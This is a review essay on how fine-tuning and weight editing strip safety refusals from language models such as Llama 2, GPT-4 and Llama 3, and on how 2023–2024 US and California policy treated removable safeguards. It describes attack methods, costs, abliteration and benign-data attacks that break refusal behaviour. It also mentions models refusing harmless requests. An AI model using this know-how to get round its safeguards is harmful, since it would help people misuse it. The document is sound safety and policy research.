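The quickest way to count refusals is to search answers for stock phrases such as "I cannot", but this misclassifies some answers. It counts a model as refusing when it gives full instructions and adds that the act is illegal, and as complying when it does something other than what was asked without saying so. In an example from Qi and colleagues, a model asked for an article linking vaccines to autism wrote one saying there was no link, and the phrase search recorded a successful attack.

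The GPT-4 judge avoids that mistake, but then the result depends on how well GPT-4 marks. Qi and colleagues checked it by having four of the paper's authors score 400 answers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that two markers would reach by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the markers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. On the five-point scale the kappa was 0.539, a moderate level of agreement. With the scores reduced to harmful or not harmful, it rose to 0.792. If chance alone would produce agreement on half the answers, a kappa of 0.792 means the markers agreed on about 90% of them.

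This check has some weaknesses. The human markers also wrote the paper. Before the final round they had discussed a practice set of answers, and the judge's explanations helped settle three of their seven serious disagreements, so the markers were not fully independent of the judge. The published rates count only answers that scored 5, and neither kappa measures agreement at exactly that cut-off.

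None of this threatens the results for deliberate attacks, because a judge would have to be wrong about most of the answers to turn 1.8% into 88.8%. The results for ordinary data leave less room for error and depend heavily on the choice of test. After training on Alpaca, Llama's rate was 16.1% on the team's own requests with the GPT-4 judge, but 5.2% on AdvBench with the phrase search. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figures were 31.8% and 20.2%. Refusals weakened on both tests, but no single figure captures the effect of harmless fine-tuning.

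AdvBench is a poor sample of what people might ask. Gade and colleagues found that 24 of its 520 instructions were slight variations on how to build a bomb and none covered biological weapons. They wrote RefusalBench, a set of 783 requests in seven categories, and hired three contractors to mark the answers without knowing which model had produced them. BadLlama complied with 99.5% of requests in most categories and with 90% of requests for hate speech. This marking is the most careful in the five papers, but outsiders cannot repeat the attack because the team withheld the model, the data and the method. Qi and colleagues published their code but held back their 330 requests. Withholding this material was reasonable, but it makes the exact figures harder to check.

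The GPT-4 study has the smallest test, with 59 requests. The original model complied with four, but three of those, such as a request for an email promoting payday loans, may not have broken OpenAI's rules. The fine-tuned model complied with 56. Given the sample size, the true rate is probably between roughly 86% and 98%, so the attack clearly worked. But Zhan and colleagues drew the test requests at random from the same pool as the training examples, and most of that pool was AdvBench. AdvBench is repetitive, so some test requests were probably close copies of training examples. One author graded the answers without knowing which model had written them, and counted answers with warnings as compliance.

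### What the models could still do

Fine-tuning mostly left the models capable, which makes it a more useful attack. In all five papers, scores before and after fine-tuning are usually close, and some increased. Yang and colleagues suggest that safety training had suppressed a few abilities and that the attack restored them.

The exceptions are in the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments. Qi and colleagues used MT-Bench, which rates a model's conversation from 1 to 10. The original model scored 8.00, and the version trained on 100 harmful examples scored 7.46. Obedience training lowered the score to 6.62 and Alpaca to 6.68, about the same as the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model. An attacker who used the examples that best evaded screening therefore ended up with a worse model. On a set of legal tasks, the version trained on harmful examples did better than the original at writing free text and worse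 at picking an answer.

These tests show that fine-tuning left the models about as capable as before, but not that they were capable enough to be dangerous. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model scored 46.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, before the attack and 47.0% after it. The attacked model no longer refuses to answer a criminal's questions, but a model that gets more than half of an exam wrong will also get many of those questions wrong.

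None of the five papers tested whether the answers would work, or whether the model would let someone do anything they could not have done with a search engine. Yang and colleagues had two people rate the harm in each answer. The raters called 76% of the answers extremely harmful, but their ratings measure how harmful an answer looks to a reader. Qi and colleagues call their assessment "somewhat conceptual" and say that judging how realistic and how large the harm is would require experts in each field.

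A user who wants a scam email or a harassment campaign mostly needs a willing model, since even a middling one writes fluent prose. Gade and colleagues expected Llama 2's worst uses to be of this kind: deception, bullying, persuasion and disinformation. Making a weapon requires detailed, correct instructions, so a willing model that gives confident wrong answers may not help. In their 2024 revision, Lermen and colleagues accepted that the misuse risk from the models available then was limited, but argued that later models would be more dangerous.

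Another reason for caution about how much the attacks added for Llama 2 is that Meta had not trained its base models to refuse. Yang and colleagues reply that base models follow instructions badly, so a chat model with its refusals removed is more useful. The comparison with WizardLM-uncensored supports them, but it covers only one rival model, and a more skilled developer might have made a better one from the same base. By contrast, nobody outside OpenAI could get a GPT-4 without safety training, so the fine-tuning service gave customers a new way to get one.

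*A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that larger Llama 3 models have greater dangerous abilities once their safeguards are removed. The same cheap procedure for removing refusals exposes much more in a strong model than in a weak one.

The procedure has also become cheaper. *Badllama 3* (2024) removed the safety training from the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 in 45 minutes on one GPU, for less than $2.50. Less than a year earlier, the budget for Llama 2's 70B model was $200. The five original papers all tested 2023 models, which are now far behind the best, but their central finding has held for 2026 models, including Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

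## What release policy assumed about safeguards (2023–2024)

In October 2023, Qi and colleagues argued that a recently proposed US framework for AI legislation failed to consider fine-tuning, as IT World Canada reported. If a regulator tests a model once and approves it, the approval is little evidence of how the model will behave after a customer fine-tunes it. A broader form of this criticism is that the people who wrote release policy in 2023 and 2024 believed safeguards would last.

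American officials acknowledged more than once that users could remove a model's safeguards, but they rarely required anyone to test a model with them removed.

### Meta's terms and OpenAI's argument

Meta's July 2023 licence for Llama 2 let people modify the model and distribute the result, though companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission. Meta supplied the model without a warranty. An acceptable use policy banned uses such as violence, fraud, malware and weapons development, and required developers to tell their users about known dangers.

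Neither the licence nor the policy discussed whether refusals would survive modification, and neither prohibited removing them. Someone who fine-tuned Llama 2 until it stopped refusing broke the terms only if they used it for a banned purpose. Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* described fine-tuning as adding layers of safety, which came closer to assuming that safeguards would last, but the guide was advice, not a condition of the licence.

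OpenAI relied on that assumption more heavily when it lobbied over the European Union's AI Act. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024), the policy brief that took the 2023 results to lawmakers, describes the company's argument. OpenAI argued that models such as GPT-3.5 were not high-risk if the provider excluded high-risk uses in its guidelines, checked periodically for misuse and took reasonable precautions. This argument works only while the precautions stay in place. By January 2024, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon all offered or had announced ways for customers to fine-tune their models. Henderson and colleagues call these services "fundamentally at odds with the safety guardrails" in the models.

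### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), on 30 October, 25 days after Qi and colleagues published. Its main category was the "dual-use foundation model", a general model with at least tens of billions of weights that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. One such task listed in the order is making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce biological or chemical weapons.

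The definition covers models that have such abilities or "could be easily modified to exhibit" them, "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards" meant to block the dangerous uses. A developer therefore could not take a model out of the category by training it to refuse.

Section 4.6, on models with widely available weights, was more explicit. It acknowledged substantial benefits to innovation but listed "the removal of safeguards within the model" as an example of the security risks. It gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report back, and the first topic listed was the risk of people fine-tuning these models or removing their safeguards.

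The order's requirements for companies were much less specific. Developers of dual-use models had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the weights from theft, and how the models performed in red-team tests. These tests were to follow guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had not yet written. Until then, companies had to report whatever red-teaming they had already done on subjects such as biological weapons and software vulnerabilities. The order defines red-teaming as a structured effort to find "flaws and vulnerabilities", which leaves open whether testers should fine-tune the model, so a company that had only tried prompts could report those results and comply.

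Few developers of open models would have had to report. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the reporting requirement covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, or $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Meta estimated that training Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open model of 2024, took about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations, or 38% of the general threshold. Although the definition took into account that safeguards could be removed, the reporting rule therefore did not cover the open models from which people were removing them.

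### The argument over marginal risk

People working on AI policy already knew before the order that safeguards could be removed. In September 2023, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues published *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* through the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. They accepted that open release had helped make ordinary software safer, because more people could find and fix its flaws, but they expected the balance to shift towards attackers for highly capable models.

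Their argument depends on safeguards being removable. Their first reason was that people with the weights can disable safeguards and may be able to add dangerous abilities by fine-tuning. They also argued that open weights help attackers discover weaknesses they would otherwise struggle to find, and that research into safety flaws is slow and expensive. They concluded that some future models would be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first, and recommended alternatives such as staged release and controlled access for researchers.

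Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, added that the hazard could grow even if the models stayed the same. Researchers were reducing the computing power needed for fine-tuning and finding ways for more people to share the computation. A hobbyist might therefore be able to remove a safeguard that only a well-equipped laboratory could have removed a year earlier.

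The best-known reply came on 31 October, the day after Biden signed his order and just before Britain's AI Safety Summit. Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, published a joint statement on safety and openness whose signatories included Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun. They conceded that malicious people could abuse open models but said the same was true of closed ones, and held that "increasing public access and scrutiny makes technology safer, not more dangerous". They did not mention refusals or their removal. Their comparison with other technology is also weak on this point, because a software patch protects everyone who installs it, but someone who wants a model without refusals has no reason to install a safer version.

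A more careful defence of openness appeared in February 2024, when Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues published *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) had already addressed the subject for policymakers in *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023). Kapoor and colleagues asked how much risk an open model adds beyond closed models and existing technology such as search engines, which they called its marginal risk. To estimate it, an analyst specifies the threat, looks at how serious it already is and what defences exist, gathers evidence of what the open model adds, considers how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties. They found that most of the published misuse studies they assessed had skipped some of these steps.

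The marginal-risk argument does not assume that safeguards last either. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues listed easy customisation and the inability to monitor users among the defining features of open models. In their view, a model without refusals adds little risk in areas where a criminal could get the same help elsewhere. According to MINT Lab's short summary, *On the Marginal Risk of Open Foundation Models*, their framework explains why the marginal risk is low in some cases and why earlier studies disagreed.

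Removable safeguards on an open model raise its marginal risk, while removable safeguards on closed models lower it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a closed model gives useful help to 10 of every 100 would-be fraudsters, and that 40 get such help once an open model with easily removed refusals appears. The open model's marginal risk is 30 more fraudsters helped. If the closed model's provider then begins selling fine-tuning, and 35 of the 100 learn to get help that way, the open model's marginal risk falls to 5, even though the closed model now helps 25 more fraudsters than before. A low marginal risk can therefore mean that the alternatives are unsafe.

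The two sides disagreed mainly about how much a model stripped of its safeguards would help an attacker. Seger and colleagues were writing about highly capable models, most of which did not yet exist, while Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues were judging the evidence on existing ones, so both positions can be right at different times. Seger, Bommasani and Henderson later all worked on the paper by Casper and colleagues, which treats every model's safeguards as removable.

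### The Stanford brief

In January 2024, during this debate, Henderson, Qi and their co-authors published their brief, the fine-tuning researchers' most direct attempt to reach policymakers. They argued that governments were wrong to sort models into open and closed, because a closed model with a fine-tuning API posed similar risks to an open one. Some lawmakers were then considering export controls on open models that would not have covered fine-tuning services for closed ones.

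The researchers recommended that providers warn customers that a model's safeguards may not survive fine-tuning. Customers who were unaware of this could be liable for the resulting harm. The researchers also wanted governments to protect researchers from liability when they publish red-teaming results, and to encourage companies to share their safety training methods so that customers could restore safeguards after fine-tuning.

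The brief listed several technical remedies: filtering the original training data, screening customers' examples, designing models that resist harmful training, filtering answers, and repeating the safety training after customers fine-tune the model. The researchers warned that none was "foolproof" and that many were at an early stage.

The brief went too far in claiming that customisable closed models carry "the same risks" as open ones. Removing refusals was about equally cheap for both in 2023, but only the provider of a closed model keeps control of it afterwards. The brief acknowledged that closed models might become easier to protect in future, with some loss of customers' privacy.

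### The NTIA report

Commerce gave the study that Biden had ordered to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), its agency for telecommunications and internet policy. NTIA asked for public comments in February 2024 and received 332. In one of them, Stanford scholars urged the agency to consider marginal risk, according to Stanford HAI's *Privacy, Safety, Security*. Mozilla, Meta, Microsoft and several civil society groups also asked for this approach. The fine-tuning researchers' brief was therefore competing with a simpler and more popular idea, which had support from their own university.

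NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (30 July 2024) consistently treats safeguards as removable. Its *Background* chapter explains that hostile users can strip safeguards by fine-tuning and then distribute the model, "ultimately limiting the value of mitigation techniques". It also notes that customers can bypass a closed model's safeguards through a fine-tuning API.

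The notes to NTIA's *Public Safety* chapter cite BadLlama for the cost of removing Llama 2's safeguards and Zhan and colleagues for the attack on GPT-4. They also cite Henderson's earlier work on self-destructing models and a Stanford news article, *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?*, about that work and the experiments by Qi and colleagues. NTIA clearly knew of the research behind the brief, though these citations do not show that it learned of the research from the brief.

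NTIA did not accept that open and closed models were equivalent. It argued that providers of closed models can screen customers' data and add safety examples during fine-tuning, and that these measures do not reliably work once people hold the weights. Providers of closed models do have more control, but Qi and colleagues had found that screening missed the examples they used to train a model to obey, and that adding refusals restored only part of the lost safety. NTIA's recommendations also omit a warning to customers, the easiest of the brief's proposals to adopt.

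NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if open weights made a difference compared with closed ones, large models posed more risk than smaller models and other technology, and future releases added to the risk from models already available. Under the third condition, if one company releases a model that becomes dangerous when its safeguards are removed, a second company with an equally capable model adds no marginal risk, however weak its safeguards are. NTIA acknowledged that the existence of other unsafe systems did not make it wise to distribute another one, but its test gives no reason to stop the second company.

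NTIA concluded that no current model gave more help with weapons than information already on the internet. Removing such a model's refusals by fine-tuning would therefore matter little. But the agency admitted that earlier evaluations of chemical, biological and nuclear risks might not cover all the available open models. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future, and recommended that the government monitor open models and prepare to act.

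NTIA worried that evidence of a model's danger might emerge only after release, when nobody could recall the model. A developer can reduce that problem by fine-tuning its own model before release and testing the result. NTIA came close to recommending this when it proposed that the government decide which models should be tested before their weights are published, but it did not specify whether testers should try to remove the safeguards.

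The monitoring scheme also leaves out the cost of removing a model's safeguards. NTIA listed ten other factors for deciding which models deserve attention, including size, computing power, training data, versatility, number of users and performance on particular tasks. An appendix illustrates the scheme with a weapon that an AI model might help someone make. Officials would estimate how much training the person needs and how hard the materials are to buy, then consult a grid of possible responses. If someone with a specialised master's degree could make the weapon with unregulated supplies, the suggested response is to restrict either the models or the materials. The only response that mentions fine-tuning is a set of security controls on fine-tuning APIs for closed models.

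### NIST's draft guidance

Four days before NTIA reported, the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, published a first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1). The draft gave developers voluntary guidance on how to anticipate misuse, measure it and decide whether a model was safe to deploy. It advised them to use red teams to test whether attackers could get around their safeguards, and cautioned that they have few ways to limit misuse after they release a model's weights.

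The institute expected attackers to try to defeat safeguards, but it set no standard for how much fine-tuning a safeguard should withstand, with what data or at what cost. Companies therefore could not use the draft to determine whether their models' refusals were durable enough to justify releasing the weights.

### California's SB 1047

California's legislature went further than any of these federal documents in August 2024, when it passed State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations and over $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks.

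The bill also applied this duty to derivatives of the original model, including unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies that somebody else had fine-tuned. The developer's written safety plan had to explain how its tests assessed the risks from later modifications. Responsibility passed to the person doing the fine-tuning only if it took at least $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations and cost more than $10 million.

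Removing refusals costs far less than the $10 million limit. BadLlama did it on a budget of $200. Almost anyone who removed a covered model's refusals would therefore have created a derivative, and the original developer would still have been responsible for having taken reasonable care. The bill also required developers to be able to shut down their models, but only the copies they still controlled, which was in effect an admission that nobody can recall an open model.

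The bill's phrase "reasonable care" did not settle whether a developer could release weights whose safeguards could be removed by fine-tuning. In 2024, no known method made refusals withstand determined fine-tuning. A developer that followed normal industry practice could argue that it had been careful, and a prosecutor could reply that a careful developer would not have released the weights. Open-source developers feared that courts would agree with the prosecutor. The bill told developers to consider guidance from bodies such as NIST, but NIST's draft did not specify how durable a safeguard had to be.

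### Which part of the claim holds

| Document | How it treats safeguards | Testing of modified models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 licence and use policy (July 2023) | Not discussed | None required |
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Removable | Left to later guidance |
| Mozilla-led statement (October 2023) | Not discussed | None proposed |
| NTIA report (July 2024) | Removable | Recommends tests before some open releases, without mentioning fine-tuning |
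| NIST AI 800-1, first draft (July 2024) | Open to circumvention | Voluntary, with no set standard |
| SB 1047 (passed August 2024) | Removable | Required, to a standard of reasonable care |

None of the six claims that safeguards last. That belief is easier to find in Meta's guide and OpenAI's lobbying than in what governments wrote. The criticism is therefore mostly wrong about what officials believed, but it is much stronger about what they asked companies to measure. Apart from SB 1047, which never became law, no document here required a developer to find out how its model would behave after fine-tuning.

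One explanation is that the drafters knew safeguards could be removed but had no measure of tamper resistance to put in a rule. NTIA's statement that "we currently have limited technical understanding" of how well different safeguards work supports this reading. A fair measure is hard to design because the result depends on the attacker's data, skill and budget, and on the choice of test.

This explains why no document set a pass mark, but not why so few required test results. Biden's order made companies report their red-team results without defining a pass, and it could have required the same tests on a fine-tuned copy of the model. Academic teams had already run such tests cheaply. Requiring companies to report the cost of the attack and the refusal rates before and after it would have given regulators figures to compare, even if they disagreed about what counted as safe.

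NTIA's judgement about capability probably explains more. Its officials did not think existing models helped much with weapons, so a rule about removing safeguards could wait. The agency was also weighing the harm to open research, the chance that developers would move abroad, and arguments that the US Constitution protects the publication of weights as speech. These are serious reasons to hesitate before banning open releases, but much weaker reasons to reject a requirement to test and report. The government postponed that requirement too, and so gave up the evidence it needed to judge when to stop waiting.

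### What became of the documents

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed a second order telling officials to identify actions taken under the old one that conflicted with the new policy, and agencies to "suspend, revise, or rescind" them where the law allowed (Federal Register, 2025). Days before the revocation, NIST had issued a second draft of AI 800-1 with more on open models and marginal risk. The NTIA report was only advice, and the monitoring it recommended now depended on an administration that had revoked the order behind it.

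Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, and could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. His objection has some merit for fine-tuning, since NTIA had noted that Meta's 8-billion-weight Llama 3 beat the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 on several tests. California passed a narrower law in 2025.

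The Mozilla statement had no legal force. Meta wrote new terms for each generation after Llama 2, and the use policy for Llama 3.2, published in September 2024, prohibited users from intentionally removing safety measures. By then Meta recognized that users might remove them, but it still could not detect this on users' machines.

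## Why so little fine-tuning is enough (2024–2026)

The 2023 experiments showed that a few training examples can undo a model's refusals, but not why. Researchers have since proposed four main explanations, which concern the opening words of an answer, the activations inside the model, the weights, and the large amount of pretraining. More than one can be right, because they address different things.

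### The opening words

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the tokens before it. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. A model that opens with "I cannot" goes on to refuse, while one that opens with "Sure, here is" usually goes on to help.

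Refusals begin in very uniform ways. On the 330 forbidden requests from the 2023 experiments, the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers forced its replies to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", that share fell to 2.1%. With Google's Gemma 7B base model, the same opening cut it from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models have learned from ordinary text that this kind of apology comes before a refusal. A model can therefore do well on a prompt test even if safety training has only made the apology likely.

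To see whether existing chat models rely on this shortcut, the team compared each one with its base model at every token of a harmful answer. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{w} P(w)\,\log\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

Here $P(w)$ and $Q(w)$ are the probabilities of the next token $w$ under the chat model and the base model. As an invented example, suppose a reply can open only by complying or refusing. If the base model complies with probability 0.9 and the chat model with probability 0.02, the divergence is about 2.16. If both models give the same probabilities at some later token, the divergence there is zero. For both Llama and Gemma, the real divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later in the answer.

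Qi and colleagues think ordinary safety training leads to this. People who write example refusals don't write ones that begin halfway through a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with an apology almost never produces a harmful opening, so the training rarely has a chance to correct what would come after one.

The consequence follows from a simple product. The chance that a model complies with a harmful request is

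$$P(\text{comply}) = P(\text{compliant opening}) \times P(\text{continuing} \mid \text{compliant opening})$$

In another invented example, a chat model gives a compliant opening to 2% of harmful requests, and after such an opening it continues to comply 90% of the time. It therefore complies with 1.8% of these requests (0.02 × 0.9) and looks safe. Fine-tuning then raises the chance of a compliant opening to 95% and changes nothing else, so the model complies with 85.5% (0.95 × 0.9). If safety training had also cut the chance of continuing to 5%, the model would comply with only 4.75% after the same fine-tuning (0.95 × 0.05).

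Fine-tuning on harmful examples concentrates on the opening of an answer because the chat model gives the first tokens of a harmful answer a very low probability, so the loss and the resulting correction are largest there. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on the 100 harmful examples from 2023 and tested it every two updates. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The fine-tuned models differed from the original mostly in the first few tokens.

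That pattern alone does not show that the opening causes the failure. Better evidence is that holding the first five tokens close to their original probabilities during fine-tuning kept the harmful share at 4.6% instead of 88.9%. This method, like adding refusals to the training data, helps only a provider that runs the fine-tuning itself.

### One direction inside the model

As a model processes text, it keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called activations, which every layer of the network updates. The list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and some concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction that corresponds to refusal. They calculated the difference between a model's average activations on 128 harmful instructions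 and its average on 128 harmless ones, and used it as a candidate direction. They did this for 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights.

When the researchers erased this direction from the activations, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions mostly stopped refusing. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions. Gemma, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. The first test indicates that refusal depends on the direction, and the second indicates that the direction is enough to cause refusal.

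Permanently editing the weights has the same effect as erasing the direction while the model runs. This edit is the basis of abliteration, which others later packaged into popular tools. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost at under $5 for a model with 70 billion weights, and the edit needs no harmful answers as training data. For the largest model in each family, scores on three tests of knowledge, science and mathematics moved by at most 1.5 points, while scores on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. TruthfulQA includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, where a model's caution probably affects its answers.

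The edit did not remove every refusal. The edited 7-billion-weight Llama 2 complied with 22.6% of the requests on a standard test when Meta's default standing instructions were in place, and with 79.9% without them. The 70-billion-weight version complied with 4.4% and 62.9%. Three Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, complied with 75–84% either way. The figures without the instructions are the relevant ones for open models, because a person running a downloaded copy can leave the instructions out.

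These experiments changed the models directly, so they don't show that fine-tuning works by weakening the same direction. But they make it less surprising that so little fine-tuning is enough. The edit to each weight matrix has rank 1, so even the smallest low-rank adaptation (LoRA) add-on can represent a change that removes most refusals.

Later work suggests that a single direction can control most refusals but is not the whole mechanism. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, and found that the harmfulness signal can survive a jailbreak that suppresses the refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including those based on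 safety and those prompted by unclear requests, and found a distinct direction for each. Pushing a model along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing too many harmless ones. Erasing a direction left other parts of the refusal mechanism in place.

The separate harmfulness signal also helps connect this work with the research on opening words. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the signal becomes clearer the further a model gets into a harmful answer, at least when researchers read it at the special tokens that normally mark the start of a reply. Safety training may therefore be shallow only in that a harmfulness signal late in an answer seldom makes the model stop.

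### A small share of the weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the weights responsible for refusal in two Llama 2 chat models. A model has to understand a request before it can decline it, so much of what it uses for refusing also serves ordinary tasks. They therefore scored each weight for its importance both to refusing harmful requests and to following ordinary instructions, then isolated the weights that mattered for refusing but not for ordinary use.

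These weights made up about 3% of the total. A second analysis, which examined components of the weight matrices instead of individual weights, gave about 2.5%. Removing them raised the share of harmful requests that the models did not refuse from 0 to over 90%, while average accuracy on six general tests changed little. This share comes from searching the responses to 100 AdvBench requests for refusal phrases, so it doesn't measure whether the responses were harmful.

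Wei and colleagues suggest that this sparsity may explain why fine-tuning compromises safety so easily, but one of their own experiments weakens the suggestion. If fine-tuning worked by overwriting the safety-critical weights, freezing them should have stopped it. Freezing protected the models only against minor modifications, and cheap fine-tuning attacks still worked. The researchers think fine-tuning may create new pathways around the original mechanism. Their main result explains why someone can cut refusal out of a model without making it much less useful, but the freezing experiment suggests that fine-tuning removes refusal in a different way.

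Three per cent is also less tiny than it sounds. In a model with 7 billion weights, it is about 210 million.

### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues, in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), attribute the fragility to the order and quantity of training. They argue that a fine-tuned model tends to return towards the behaviour it learned in pretraining, which they call elasticity. Their theoretical argument treats training as data compression, since a model that predicts a text well could also be used to store it in less space. Alignment uses much less data than pretraining, so the derivation implies that further training weakens the model's fit to the alignment data much faster than its fit to the pretraining data, possibly by orders of magnitude.

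In their experiments, the effects of alignment declined quickly at first and then much more slowly as the model approached its pretrained behaviour. The tendency was stronger in larger models and in models pretrained on more data. If that pattern held generally, larger models would lose their safety training more readily.

### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data also weakened Llama 2's refusals in 2023, and Qi and colleagues suggest that the opening tokens are responsible here too. Chat models have learned to begin helpful answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!". Answers in task-specific data usually omit these phrases, so the first updates strongly shift the model away from its usual openings and may also disrupt the openings it uses for refusals.

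The timing supports this, since most of the increase came in the first ten updates. Ten updates on data for writing database queries raised the harmful share from 1.5% to 13.6%, and ten on data for summarising conversations raised it to 22.1%. After more than 600 updates, the figures were 14.9% and 25.5%. In a separate set of runs, making the first ten updates smaller cut the final harmful share from 15.4% to 3.3% for database queries and from 23.4% to 3.8% for summaries, and the models learned both tasks just as well. Smaller early updates did not help against the 100 harmful examples, where the share was 88.9% without them and 89.4% with them. At least some of the damage from harmless data therefore comes from abrupt early training, an accident that a careful developer can avoid.

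Two papers from 2026 examined harmless data more closely. In *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained 16 models on harmless examples designed to break the link between a refusal's opening words and the refusal that normally follows. They also trained control models on the same kind of data without this design. For three of the open models, the table gives the percentage of answers to harmful requests that an automatic judge rated safe.

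| Model and test | Original | After plain fine-tuning | After designed examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvBench | 94 | 88 | 34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SORRY-Bench | 79 | 35 | 14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, AdvBench | 96 | 67 | 47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, SORRY-Bench | 93 | 38 | 24 |
| Qwen2 7B, AdvBench | 99 | 75 | 36 |
| Qwen2 7B, SORRY-Bench | 54 | 36 | 48 |

The designed examples usually did more damage than plain fine-tuning, and the AdvBench results support Guo and colleagues' conclusion that plain fine-tuning cannot account for the effect. On SORRY-Bench, however, plain fine-tuning alone did most of the damage to the two Llama models and hurt Qwen2 more than the designed examples did.

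With 100 or 200 examples the effect was negligible, so this method needs far more data than the ten harmful examples used in 2023. For the 13 open models, 1,000 examples were enough. For three closed models from Google and OpenAI, the researchers used the full dataset of about 52,000. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite went from 99.6% safe answers on AdvBench to 54.0%. Some models also became less capable. OpenAI's gpt-oss lost much of its skill at database queries, while the Gemma 2 models kept most of theirs.

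Plain fine-tuning made these models refuse less often. After the designed training, they still opened with refusal words but then gave the harmful answer, so a phrase search for "I cannot" would record these answers as refusals. In the earlier experiment, base models that began with an apology went on to refuse. Guo and colleagues had therefore changed what follows the opening and left the opening itself intact.

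Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, examine how fine-tuning changes a model's responses, whatever the subject of the data. Harmful fine-tuning trains a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Models also refuse some harmless requests because their wording resembles that of a harmful one. Training a model to answer those requests teaches the same shift from refusing to complying, which can carry over to harmful requests.

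One study tested three small Llama and Qwen models on a harmfulness scale from 1, a clear refusal, to 5. After ordinary fine-tuning on Alpaca data, the models averaged between 1.00 and 1.13 on AdvBench. Training on harmless requests that the original model was inclined to refuse produced averages of 2.08 to 2.82, and training on openly harmful data produced averages of 4.59 to 4.74. A moderation model flagged none of the harmless examples, so a provider screening customers' data for harmful content would have missed them.

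Wang and colleagues find that refusals collapse only when training requires a large shift from refusing to complying and the model has no easy way to fit the data without becoming more compliant in general. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on two harmless datasets that used the same answers. The original model refused 91% of the requests in the first and 94% in the second. It failed to refuse 69% of harmful requests after training on the first dataset, but only 5% after training on the second. The second dataset had a predictable surface feature that the model could learn to disregard, so the model's behaviour on harmful requests hardly changed. A third dataset lacked that feature, but the original model refused only 33% of its requests. Training on it also had little effect, and the model failed to refuse 11% of harmful requests.

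A further test varied only how often the model refused the harmless requests before training. When it had refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of them, its harmfulness score after training was 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, respectively. This rise is good evidence for the mechanism, though each figure comes from a single training run. The training did not make the model generally erratic, since it refused 3.5% of ordinary instructions afterwards, compared with 3.0% before.

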